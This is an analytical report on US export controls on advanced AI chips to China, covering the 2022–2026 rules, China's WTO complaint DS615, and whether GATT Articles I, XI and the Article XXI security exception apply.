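# China's legal and diplomatic case against semiconductor export controls

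## What are the US chip controls, and why does China call them hegemony?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced computer chips, which are used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and of the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, has revised the restrictions repeatedly, usually to tighten them but occasionally to allow exports of particular chips. China has challenged the restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main treaties on world trade, and has repeatedly protested new US measures. Chinese officials call the policy technological hegemony, meaning roughly that one country uses its dominance in a technology to keep others from catching up.

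The controls are also the closest thing yet to a supplier-run compute regime, in which supplier states decide who may obtain advanced AI chips or computing power, and on what conditions. A supplier state is a country whose firms make a chip, machine or material that others cannot easily replace, so its government can restrict access to it. Whether China would ever accept such a regime depends partly on what it objects to in the current controls.

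### Why a few states control the supply

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. US firms, mainly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of the best ones. Engineers almost everywhere design chips with software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC produces most of the world's advanced processors. Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it, and nearly all of that comes from two South Korean firms and one American one. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that only a few companies can make these chips and that the memory is in short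 supply.

The factories depend on machines that are just as hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply equipment for coating and developing the silicon wafers, and American firms supply much of the equipment for etching and inspecting them. A government with one of these companies on its territory can therefore block a stage of production that the rest of the industry needs. The US government can restrict more of the industry than most, because nearly every advanced chip is designed or made with American software or equipment, wherever the factory is. China is working to replace each of these foreign inputs but has not yet done so for the most advanced chips.

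### How the US system works

The Commerce Control List in US export law describes goods, software and technical knowledge by their characteristics and gives each kind a classification number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that started the present policy, added one entry for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them. Anyone sending such an item to China needs a licence from the Bureau. The Bureau reviews most applications under a presumption of denial, which means officials start from refusal and the applicant has to give them a reason to decide otherwise. In 2022 it reserved the more lenient case-by-case review, which has no starting presumption, mainly for chip factories in China that belong to companies from the United States or certain partner countries.

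A second list, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that need a licence, usually refused, to receive goods covered by US export rules. The 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. Four of them had been listed because US officials believed their supercomputers were used in nuclear explosive work.

The foreign direct product rule extends licence requirements to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Without it, a Chinese company could get around both lists by ordering its chips from Taiwan. If a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it, the chip counts as a direct product of US technology because TSMC uses American machines, even though it never enters the United States. If the chip's performance is high enough, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. In 2022 the Bureau wrote two new rules of this type,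 for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and widened an older one that applies to firms on the Entity List.

One provision even requires a company headquartered in China to get a US licence before sending the technology for producing such a chip from China to any other country, if it developed that technology using certain US-controlled software. The Bureau justified this by saying that Chinese firms had designed chips, had them made abroad, and then diverted them to the Chinese military. The rule also requires American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even when they cannot tell what the chips are for. Chinese officials call all this "long-arm jurisdiction", their term for US rules that bind firms and transactions outside the United States. The term seems accurate as a description of how far the rules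 extend.

### Tightening, 2022 to 2024

The Bureau brought the first rule into force in stages between 7 and 21 October 2022, without the usual period for public comment, citing urgency. It called the new control "unilateral" and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same technology.

The Bureau used "multilateral regime" to mean a supplier club, a group of exporting states that agree on common lists of goods to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does this for nuclear materials and equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement does it for arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments would ordinarily settle controls on chips and chipmaking machines through it. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Russia, but not China. They decide by consensus, so new chip controls would have needed Russia's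 agreement, which few people expected in 2022.

Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, the two governments that mattered most to its chip controls. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, added a licence requirement for some of the company's older but still advanced models that September. Neither government named China in its measure. Each acted under its own national law, and no treaty or common licensing body connects the three countries' controls.

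The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it both calculated and exchanged data with other chips quickly, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that calculated as quickly as before but had slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023, dropped the test of link speed and instead measured calculating power, both in total and relative to the size of the chip. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, and to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent wherever they operate. In December 2024, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added further foreign direct product rules and extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, to high-bandwidth memory. Officials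 added about 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time.

The Biden administration issued its most ambitious chip controls in its last days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a worldwide system, run by the US as supplier, for controlling access to computing power. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to AI chips and controlled the export of some AI models. Industry and several US allies objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

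### Licensed sales, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration then both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits. It allowed the sales in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. On 30 September the Bureau extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed a trade truce, the Bureau suspended that extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

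In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government. The terms followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. For the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial, provided that the exporter met a list of conditions:

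- Sales to China must not delay any order from a customer in the United States, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

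The concession covers only deliveries inside China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre abroad, the presumption of denial still applies. The United States allows sales to China on conditions, with a cap on quantity and a say over who uses the chips afterwards.

Few sales followed, at least at first. In February Nvidia obtained a licence for a small number of H200 chips, subject to inspection and a 25% duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, with each licence covering up to 75,000 chips. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that none had arrived, partly because the Chinese government had told its companies to wait.

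### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use the best American chips by renting them. In *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026), Stanciuc notes that they could lawfully rent Nvidia's top models by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, since only the results crossed a border, and it confirmed that view in 2014.

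The Bureau narrowed this opening in November 2026 with a rule it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It dated the announcement 15 November, released the text on the 16th and brought the rule into force on the 19th. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new label for advanced AI. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, gives the fullest account of the terms.

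The rule controls chip exports rather than the contracts for renting computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is one of more than twenty such countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by 2026 standards. The Bureau counts linked data centres as one. An operator that bought its chips for other customers and later takes on Chinese ones above the threshold also needs a licence. Data centres that already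 served Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, even when no Chinese customer is involved. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the sale. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. A sale to a Brazilian or Malaysian company with no Chinese connection therefore needs Washington's permission, while a sale to an American competitor in the same city may not. In the same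 rule, the Bureau formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Little had changed by early December. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but did not resolve the chip dispute (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Members of Congress were pressing for more enforcement. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China. The committee had by then authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declined to appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

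### What the United States says the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls in 2022 by saying that advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment were "enabling military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction", and human rights abuses. It cited faster military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for jamming and electronic warfare, and the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. On human rights, it said China was using AI tools to "monitor, track, and surveil citizens".

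To justify requiring licences for ordinary Chinese internet companies as well, the Bureau relied on what it calls military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers that separate civilian research and industry from the armed forces. It argued that under such a policy a seller can no longer tell which items will reach a military user, so a control that depends on the seller's knowledge of the end use is ineffective. The breadth of the rules depends on this argument. A control on all advanced chips for the entire country is a reasonable precaution if one accepts it, but otherwise most of the trade that the rules stop is civilian.

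US officials have also justified the controls as a way to stay ahead of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened the H200 rule of January 2026 by citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and said its conditions were meant in part to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed America's. Oddly, this franker language appears in a rule that loosened the controls. Politicians have been blunter, as when John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the remote-access rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". The Bureau treats the lead as part of national security, and a government can sincerely believe that. But because a lead is relative, trying to preserve one gives the United States a reason to object to any Chinese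 progress, even if it has no military use.

### What Chinese officials mean by technological hegemony

In Chinese official usage, technological hegemony means using dominance in a technology to hold back other countries' development, and so to preserve that dominance. The Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, is harsher than the English one and suggests domination by force more than leadership. China's Foreign Ministry set out the idea in February 2023, in the technology section of a long paper on American hegemony. The ministry accused the United States of monopolising key technologies, suppressing foreign competitors such as the telecommunications company Huawei, and stretching the idea of national security to justify both.

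The accusation of hegemony is therefore about purpose as much as law. Chinese officials can accept that states may control weapons, and even goods that help make them, while arguing that the United States has gone well beyond that to protect its own position. US officials reply that the controls are narrow, covering a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence".

Chinese spokespeople do not always call the controls hegemony. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026 by calling it economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction. The Commerce Ministry's reply that day, reported in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), did not mention hegemony either. Both ministries made the familiar complaints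 that the US was overstretching the concept of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries.

### The World Trade Organization

To bring a case, China has had to put its complaint in the terms of trade law, because hegemony is not a legal category. The WTO has more than 160 members, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and, since 2001, China. They have agreed to follow common rules, which for trade in goods are chiefly those of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A member that believes another has broken the rules must first request consultations, or talks. If these don't settle the matter within 60 days, the complainant may ask for a panel, normally of three people, which hears the case and issues a report. Unless one side appeals, the membership adopts the report almost automatically and it becomes binding. Appeals go to the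 Appellate Body, which should have seven members but has had none since November 2020 because the United States has blocked appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the report from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will hear, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void. China requested consultations with the United States over the chip controls in December 2022.

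## What did China claim at the WTO, and do the controls break the ordinary trade rules?

China filed its request on 12 December 2022, two months after the first chip rule, and the WTO numbered the case DS615. The Commerce Ministry announced it the same day and called the US policy "a typical practice of trade protectionism", as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The WTO's *Estados Unidos* (2022), the official Spanish version of the request, is nine pages long. Most of it describes American regulations, while the legal claims take up about a page, with a sentence or two on each.

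Such brevity is normal, because a request for consultations only has to identify the measures at issue and indicate the legal basis for the complaint. A government argues its case in full only before a panel. China has not asked for a panel, so anyone judging its claims has to work out much of the argument themselves.

### What China attacked

China challenged the whole American export control system as well as the October 2022 rule. Its complaint lists the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is the statute behind the controls, and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. It also lists the October 2022 rule and the Bureau's published answers to frequently asked questions about that rule. A further clause covers any later amendment, replacement or extension. Without that clause, much of the complaint would be out of date, because the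 Bureau has rewritten the rules so often since then. A panel would still have to decide whether a later rule was close enough to the original to be covered.

China's specific targets included the new chip entries on the Commerce Control List, the presumption of denial, the foreign direct product rules and the limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chip factories. China also objected to an end-use control that requires a licence to send any item covered by US rules, however ordinary, to a Chinese factory that the exporter knows makes sufficiently advanced chips. The threshold was the 16- or 14-nanometre manufacturing generation for processors, 18 nanometres for working memory and 128 layers for flash memory.

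China made two complaints about the Entity List. The first was that many listed companies need a licence even for EAR99 goods, which are goods that US rules cover but the Commerce Control List does not mention. The Bureau describes these as low-technology consumer goods, and most other buyers do not need a licence for them. The second complaint was about how companies get on and off the list. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only unanimously. A department that loses the vote can appeal within the government, but the company has no comparable appeal.

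To argue that the US system was excessive, China counted about 2,800 items on the Commerce Control List and about 1,800 under what it called the international export control regime, leaving roughly 1,000 that the United States controls alone. It gave no source for either number. As examples of the international regime, it named a UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction and the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Those texts contain few lists of goods, and none of advanced chips. The detailed lists of dual-use goods come mainly from groups of supplier countries, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which China does not belong to and did not name. The 1,800 items presumably include those lists, in which case China was judging the US controls against standards that other exporters wrote, partly without its participation.

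The gap is also a poor measure of how much trade the controls stop. Many of the extra entries cover fairly modest goods that the United States controls mainly because of countries such as Iran and North Korea, and ordinary Chinese buyers can get these goods without a licence. The entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them matter far more to China, but they add only two to the count.

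In *Why the WTO dispute on U.S. export restrictions matters*, Svetlicinii (2022) argues that governments traditionally agreed export controls in treaties and common lists, and that the United States departed from this with the 2018 Act by controlling commercial goods for the sake of "economic security". Svetlicinii is a law professor at the University of Macau and wrote the piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. However, the United States had unilateral controls long before 2018. The contrast between agreed and unilateral controls also does not help to show a breach of trade law, because a control restricts trade just as much if forty governments agree on it as if one government acts alone.

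China also complained that traders, including foreign ones, must go through as many as 29 steps to find out what American law requires of them. The regulations set out these 29 steps as a sequence of questions. Traders usually need fewer, because those whose goods fall outside the rules can stop after the first few.

In the most political part of its request, China argued that the United States applies export controls to civilian goods in order to weaken other countries' technological development and keep its own lead. China accepted that controls can properly be used to promote global security and honour non-proliferation commitments. As evidence of the American motive, it cited the 2018 Act's statement that national security requires the United States to maintain "its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors". The rest of the passage weakens this evidence.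 It requires officials to check continually that the controls do not themselves damage American leadership and competitiveness, so Congress was at least partly warning against controlling too much.

China's other evidence is much better. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan gave a speech about keeping ahead in certain basic technologies, including advanced logic and memory chips. He said the United States had once been content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy and research group that follows trade negotiations, reported these quotations.

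However, the United States' reasons for the controls do not affect whether it broke the main rules China relies on, because those rules apply to export restrictions whatever their purpose. The reasons matter only when a panel decides whether an exception excuses a breach.

### How the complaint grew

China revised its request in February 2023 and added to it in September 2023 and January 2025. Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026), the fullest legal analysis of the dispute, describes these changes as generally expanding on China's grievances. The United States answered the February revision in March 2023 with a letter nearly identical to its first reply.

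By September 2023 China had sharpened its complaint to challenge decisions to add particular Chinese organisations to the Entity List. It also claimed that the measures broke the rules "individually and collectively", which would allow a panel to rule against the system as a whole as well as its parts. It suggested that the Bureau had violated the US Administrative Procedure Act by giving traders no chance to comment on the October 2022 rule beforehand. This argument looks weak because Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act.

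China's most important addition by then was the argument that the controls went beyond what the WTO's security exceptions permit, because the United States was using the controls to preserve its economic and technological "leadership". China's original request had not mentioned those exceptions.

In January 2025 China added later versions of the American rules to its case. It pointed out that the Bureau now applied a presumption of approval to some licences for countries other than China, and objected that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent needed licences. The presumption of approval helps China's case. When two buyers need a licence for the same chip, and officials presume approval for one country and denial for the other, China can prove unequal treatment from the text of the regulations alone.

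### The claims

China has made the same seven claims throughout, four under GATT and three under the WTO's agreements on investment measures, patents and services.

| Provision | What it requires of a member | What China accuses the United States of |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article I | To give every member the best treatment it gives any country | Treating exports to China worse than exports of like goods to other members |
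| GATT Article XI | Not to ban or limit exports except by taxes and other charges | Restricting exports to China through licences |
| GATT Article X:1 | To publish its trade rules promptly | Telling some companies about the new rules before publishing them |
| GATT Article X:3 | To administer its trade rules in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way | Running the Entity List and the licensing system unevenly |
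| Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures, Article 2 | Not to adopt investment measures that break GATT Article XI | Adopting controls that are also investment measures |
| Agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), Article 28 | To let patent owners transfer and license their patents | Preventing owners from doing so |
| Agreement on services (GATS), Article VI | To administer rules on services fairly and let those affected seek a review | Failing to do either, especially in its rules on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers |

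### Export licences and Article XI

China's best claim is under Article XI, which generally forbids quantitative restrictions, including those a government imposes through "export licences or other measures". The Bureau requires a licence for advanced chips bound for China and for years refused most applications. When it announced the 2022 rule, it said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips. On an ordinary reading, Article XI covers this licence requirement.

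Jaffe sets out an answer the United States could give. The drafters of GATT wanted governments to protect their industries with tariffs instead of quotas, so by "export licences" they may have meant only the licences that officials use to share out a quota. Officials use a security licence, by contrast, to decide whether a particular buyer can be trusted. No panel has ruled on a security export licence under Article XI, but three panel rulings on other kinds of licence are the nearest thing to precedents.

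The oldest ruling is also about chips. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that its companies would stop selling semiconductors abroad at very low prices. Its trade ministry then monitored export prices and pressed the companies to comply. The European Economic Community, whose manufacturers had to buy the chips, complained under GATT, and a panel ruled in its favour in 1988. The panel decided that official pressure could be a restriction even without a binding law, because Article XI covers "other measures". It also objected to Japan taking up to three months to issue licences for chips bound for countries other than the United States.

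Jaffe reads the case as one about licences that worked like a quota, and thinks it could help the Americans for that reason. But I am not aware that the panel limited its finding on licences in that way. It based the finding on the delay in issuing them, and if a three-month delay is a restriction, a refusal must be one too.

The United States won the next case, against India, which required import licences for many farm, textile and industrial goods and let officials refuse them. In 1999 a panel held that any discretionary or non-automatic import licence is a restriction under Article XI, because officials can use it to keep goods out. The ruling concerns imports, but the same sentence of Article XI covers exports, and the panel relied on the 1988 ruling about Japan's exports. If a later panel followed this reasoning, the Bureau's power to refuse any application would be enough to breach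 Article XI.

The third ruling is more helpful to the United States. In a case decided in 2012 about China's own restrictions on exports of industrial raw materials, the panel accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that another GATT provision permits, provided the licences add no further restriction. China's system failed this test because officials could demand unspecified "other" documents and so had undefined discretion to refuse. Jaffe infers that the United States might avoid a finding of breach if its criteria are clear enough and a panel expects the security exception to apply. China would reply that the criteria are not clear. The Bureau may list any organisation that it reasonably believes threatens US national security or foreign policy interests, and the examples in its regulations are only illustrative.

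Even if the criteria were clear, the United States would still need the exception. This ruling would only let a panel consider the exception earlier. The ruling also has less authority than the other two, because the Appellate Body set aside the findings on licences on the procedural ground that the complainants had not presented those claims clearly enough.

WTO guidance, like the rulings on Japan and India, suggests that Article XI covers security controls. Since 2012 members have had to notify the WTO of all their quantitative restrictions, including non-automatic licences, and give a legal justification for each. The WTO's guide to the practice lists the security exception as a possible justification, which would make little sense if security controls were outside Article XI. Members must also justify restrictions they adopt under treaties outside the WTO. Jaffe knew of no American notification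 of the chip controls, and China had not complained about the lack of one.

Jaffe nonetheless calls the precedents "dizzyingly contradictory" and the question of breach a close call. This seems too generous to the United States. Much of the evidence on the American side is that governments did not make certain arguments. For example, the countries that challenged China's rare-earth controls did not use Article XI against its conditions on who could export. But complainants leave out arguments for many reasons, and these countries had an easier argument based on the promises China made when it joined the WTO.

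The American position has also become harder to defend since January 2026. The H200 rule's cap on shipments to China and Macau is effectively a quota, and officials enforce it through licences. Article XI would therefore probably cover the licences for these chips even on the narrow reading.

It is harder to say whether Article XI covers the foreign direct product rules, which can require TSMC to get an American licence to send a chip from Taiwan to China. In that case, the United States is restricting another member's exports. Article XI does not expressly limit the duty to goods leaving a member's own territory, but governments usually regulate exports from their own ports, and no panel appears to have decided the point. China has also objected politically. According to Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, it told the WTO's Goods Council in November 2022 that the United States broke the rules and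 "bullies other members" into breaking them.

### Unequal treatment and Article I

Article I contains the most-favoured-nation rule, which applies to all the "rules and formalities" of exporting. If a member gives an advantage to a product bound for one country, it must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product bound for every other member. Jaffe repeatedly says that Article I outlaws most-favoured-nation treatment, when it requires it, but this error does not undermine the rest of the analysis.

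The basic claim is that the United States treats the same product differently depending on where it is going. An exporter selling an H200, for example, faces much stricter rules if the buyer is in China than if the buyer is in Japan. China would not have to show that the Bureau had refused anyone a licence, because a WTO member can challenge a rule "as such", and WTO procedure presumes that a breach causes harm. The United States might respond that its regulations do not require officials to refuse licences. Jaffe thinks China could then argue that a presumption of denial works as a general rule of refusal.

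Jaffe is still doubtful that China would win, mainly because there is almost no case law. The WTO's index of rulings lists none on Article I and export controls. Governments have rarely challenged each other's security measures, perhaps because they have similar measures of their own. When Czechoslovakia brought such a challenge in 1949, the other GATT members turned directly to the security exception and rejected the complaint. Western governments also coordinated controls on exports to communist countries from 1949, first through a committee called COCOM, and Jaffe argues that this long practice gives export controls a presumption of legitimacy.

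The practice is less relevant than it seems. COCOM's main targets, the Soviet Union and China, had no rights under GATT at the time, so they could not have complained that COCOM members treated them worse than other countries. Jaffe also notes that the countries that challenged China's rare-earth controls did not cite Article I. They had little reason to, since China restricted exports to all foreign buyers and they did not accuse it of favouring some.

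The closest recent case ended without a ruling. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays. Exporters could previously get one bulk licence for many shipments to South Korea, but now had to apply separately. South Korea complained to the WTO under Articles I and XI. It argued that Japan had not imposed similar restrictions on shipments to other members. Japan's trade minister called the system consistent with WTO rules, but the government never filed a written answer to the complaint. The WTO agreed in 2020 to set up a panel, but South Korea withdrew the case in March 2023, as relations improved and Japan eased the controls.

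South Korea's complaint sets no precedent, but it is evidence that China is not alone in reading the treaty this way. South Korea, a US ally with a large chip industry, argued that unequal security licensing broke both articles and that Article XI covers more than quotas. Its complaint was narrower than China's because it objected more to how Japan ran the controls than to their existence. The case also helps explain why there are so few rulings. South Korea wanted the materials more than a judgment, and it could get them sooner through an agreement with Japan.

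China would probably win on Article I if a panel reached the question, though less surely than on Article XI. The special terms for the H200 may help China's case. Article XI allows members to charge for exports, but Article I forbids them to charge more for exports to one member than to another. If the United States takes 25% of the proceeds only when the chips go to China, it is hard to call that equal treatment. The claim is weaker for Chinese companies abroad, because GATT protects goods according to their destination, and a chip ordered for a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia is an export to Malaysia.

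### The smaller claims

The facts support China's complaint about publication, but the legal claim is doubtful. China cited an Nvidia securities filing dated 26 August 2022, six weeks before the Bureau released the rule. In it, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence, with immediate effect, for future exports of certain chips to China. Other traders had no official text to consult. But the duty to publish covers rules "of general application", and the United States could argue that its letter to Nvidia was an individual decision. GATT has a stricter provision against enforcing new restrictions before publishing them, but it covers only imports. Winning would also achieve little, because the Bureau published the rule long ago.

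The claim about unfair administration has a different problem. The duty it invokes concerns how officials apply a rule, which panels have generally distinguished from the rule's content, and the voting procedure for the Entity List is arguably part of the content. China might do better by pointing to the US government's reversals over the H20 in 2025. Those decisions came after the last addendum to its complaint, so China would have to persuade a panel that the complaint covered them. Jaffe leaves the claim aside because it depends so heavily on the facts.

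The investment claim adds almost nothing to China's case because it succeeds only if the controls break Article XI and are also investment measures. Jaffe suggests that China could meet the second condition by arguing that limits on chip sales discourage investment in the industry. But nearly every trade restriction affects investment, and the investment agreement is aimed at conditions governments place on investors, such as a requirement to buy local parts. A panel that had already found a breach of Article XI would probably see no need to rule on the investment claim.

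The patent claim is weaker still. US export controls restrict the transfer of unpublished technical knowledge, whereas patents are public documents that anyone in China can read. The controls can spoil a licensing deal, because a patent licence is worth much less if the owner is not allowed to explain how to use the invention. But TRIPS protects the nationals of other members, and many of the patent owners whom US rules restrict are American. China's best example would probably be a Chinese company that needs a US export licence to send some of its own chip technology abroad.

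Under the services agreement, China mainly objects to the rule that stops Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China, for example by servicing machines. The agreement deals chiefly with how a member treats foreign suppliers in its own market, so it is an awkward basis for challenging limits on a member's own citizens. China's complaint about review is stronger, because the same exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act that weakens its complaint about public comment also removes the usual route for challenging the Bureau's decisions in an American court.

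### The American answers

Other members can join consultations if they have a substantial trade interest in the dispute and the government facing the complaint agrees that the interest is well founded. Russia asked to join on 22 December 2022, arguing that American controls also restricted exports to Russia, including goods made outside the United States. Taiwan asked on 3 January 2023. It cited the importance of its trade with the United States and its large share of the world semiconductor market, and said it had "a high trade interest in knowing" how the dispute would affect supply and demand. The South China Morning Post noted that Taiwan favoured neither side. According to the Taipei Times, members that join consultations have usually observed without taking an active part.

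The United States refused Russia's request and accepted Taiwan's, both on 9 February. It told Russia that it would not engage in "business-as-usual activity" after the invasion of Ukraine, and that it did not consider Russia's trade interest well founded. Only the second reason is relevant under WTO rules, and it was defensible, since China had complained about controls on exports to China and Russia was mostly concerned with controls on exports to Russia. In the letter to Taiwan, Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, noted Taiwan's points about its trade ties with the United States and its 26 percent share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021. Pagán added that accepting the request did not change the American view that the WTO cannot review questions of national security.

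The United States had already taken that position in its reply to China in January 2023. It agreed to hold consultations but called national security questions "political matters not susceptible to review" in WTO dispute settlement, and claimed the right to decide for itself what its essential security interests require. It did not argue that its licences fall outside Article XI or that Article I permits it to treat China differently. Third World Network quotes Chinese diplomats as "stunned" on another occasion that the United States had answered more than 40 of their questions identically, saying only that its export controls complied with American law and its WTO obligations.

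The United States has a tactical reason for saying so little about the ordinary rules. If it defended the controls under those rules, it would be harder to maintain that no panel may judge the controls. But saying little leaves its position almost entirely dependent on the security exception in GATT Article XXI.

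## Would the national-security exception excuse the controls?

Article XXI lets a WTO member break the other GATT rules to protect its security, but only in listed circumstances. Under paragraph (b), a member may do whatever "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action falls under one of three branches:

- Branch (i) covers actions "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived".
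- Branch (ii) covers actions relating to trade in arms, ammunition and "implements of war", and to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- Branch (iii) covers actions "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States could not rely on branch (i), because a chip is not nuclear material, even if someone uses it to design a warhead. It would have to rely on branch (ii), which covers military supply, or branch (iii), which covers emergencies. The WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain almost the same exception, and its investment agreement adopts the GATT exception itself, so deciding whether the GATT exception applies would largely settle China's smaller claims too.

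Governments fairly often cite Article XXI outside formal disputes, but very few of the restrictions that rely on it have come before a WTO panel. A 2023 WTO report, cited in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024), counted 108 notified trade restrictions that relied on the article, or 15% of the total.

### Who decides whether the exception applies

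The United States reads paragraph (b) as self-judging, which means that a government may decide for itself when the paragraph applies and no tribunal may review that decision. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which argues WTO cases for the government, defended this reading in a dispute with Hong Kong. According to its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022), "nothing" in GATT stops a member from taking "any action" that "it considers necessary", so the member alone decides. In its *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021), USTR told the panel that it could not review a security judgment "without substituting its own judgment for the Member's".

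Ikeda (2021), in *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, collects the other arguments on the American side. One is that a clause of the WTO's dispute rules applies only where a party "considers" something and a panel "determines" it, so the negotiators knew how to provide for review when they wanted it. Another comes from the 1947 records, in which an American negotiator said that in wartime nobody would question a country's need "to determine for itself what its security interests are".

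The opposing view is that "which it considers" gives a member wide discretion to decide what its essential interests are and what it must do to protect them, but not whether its action falls under one of the branches. If members could decide that too, the branches would limit nothing, and the European Union said a government could then declare pigs to be fissionable material. The grammar of branch (iii) also favours this view, because the action itself must be "taken in time of war", regardless of what the member considers. In 1947, the American delegation debated internally whether to let each member decide if its action related to the listed subjects, and voted against it. One of the delegates warned the other countries that too broad an exception would allow "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

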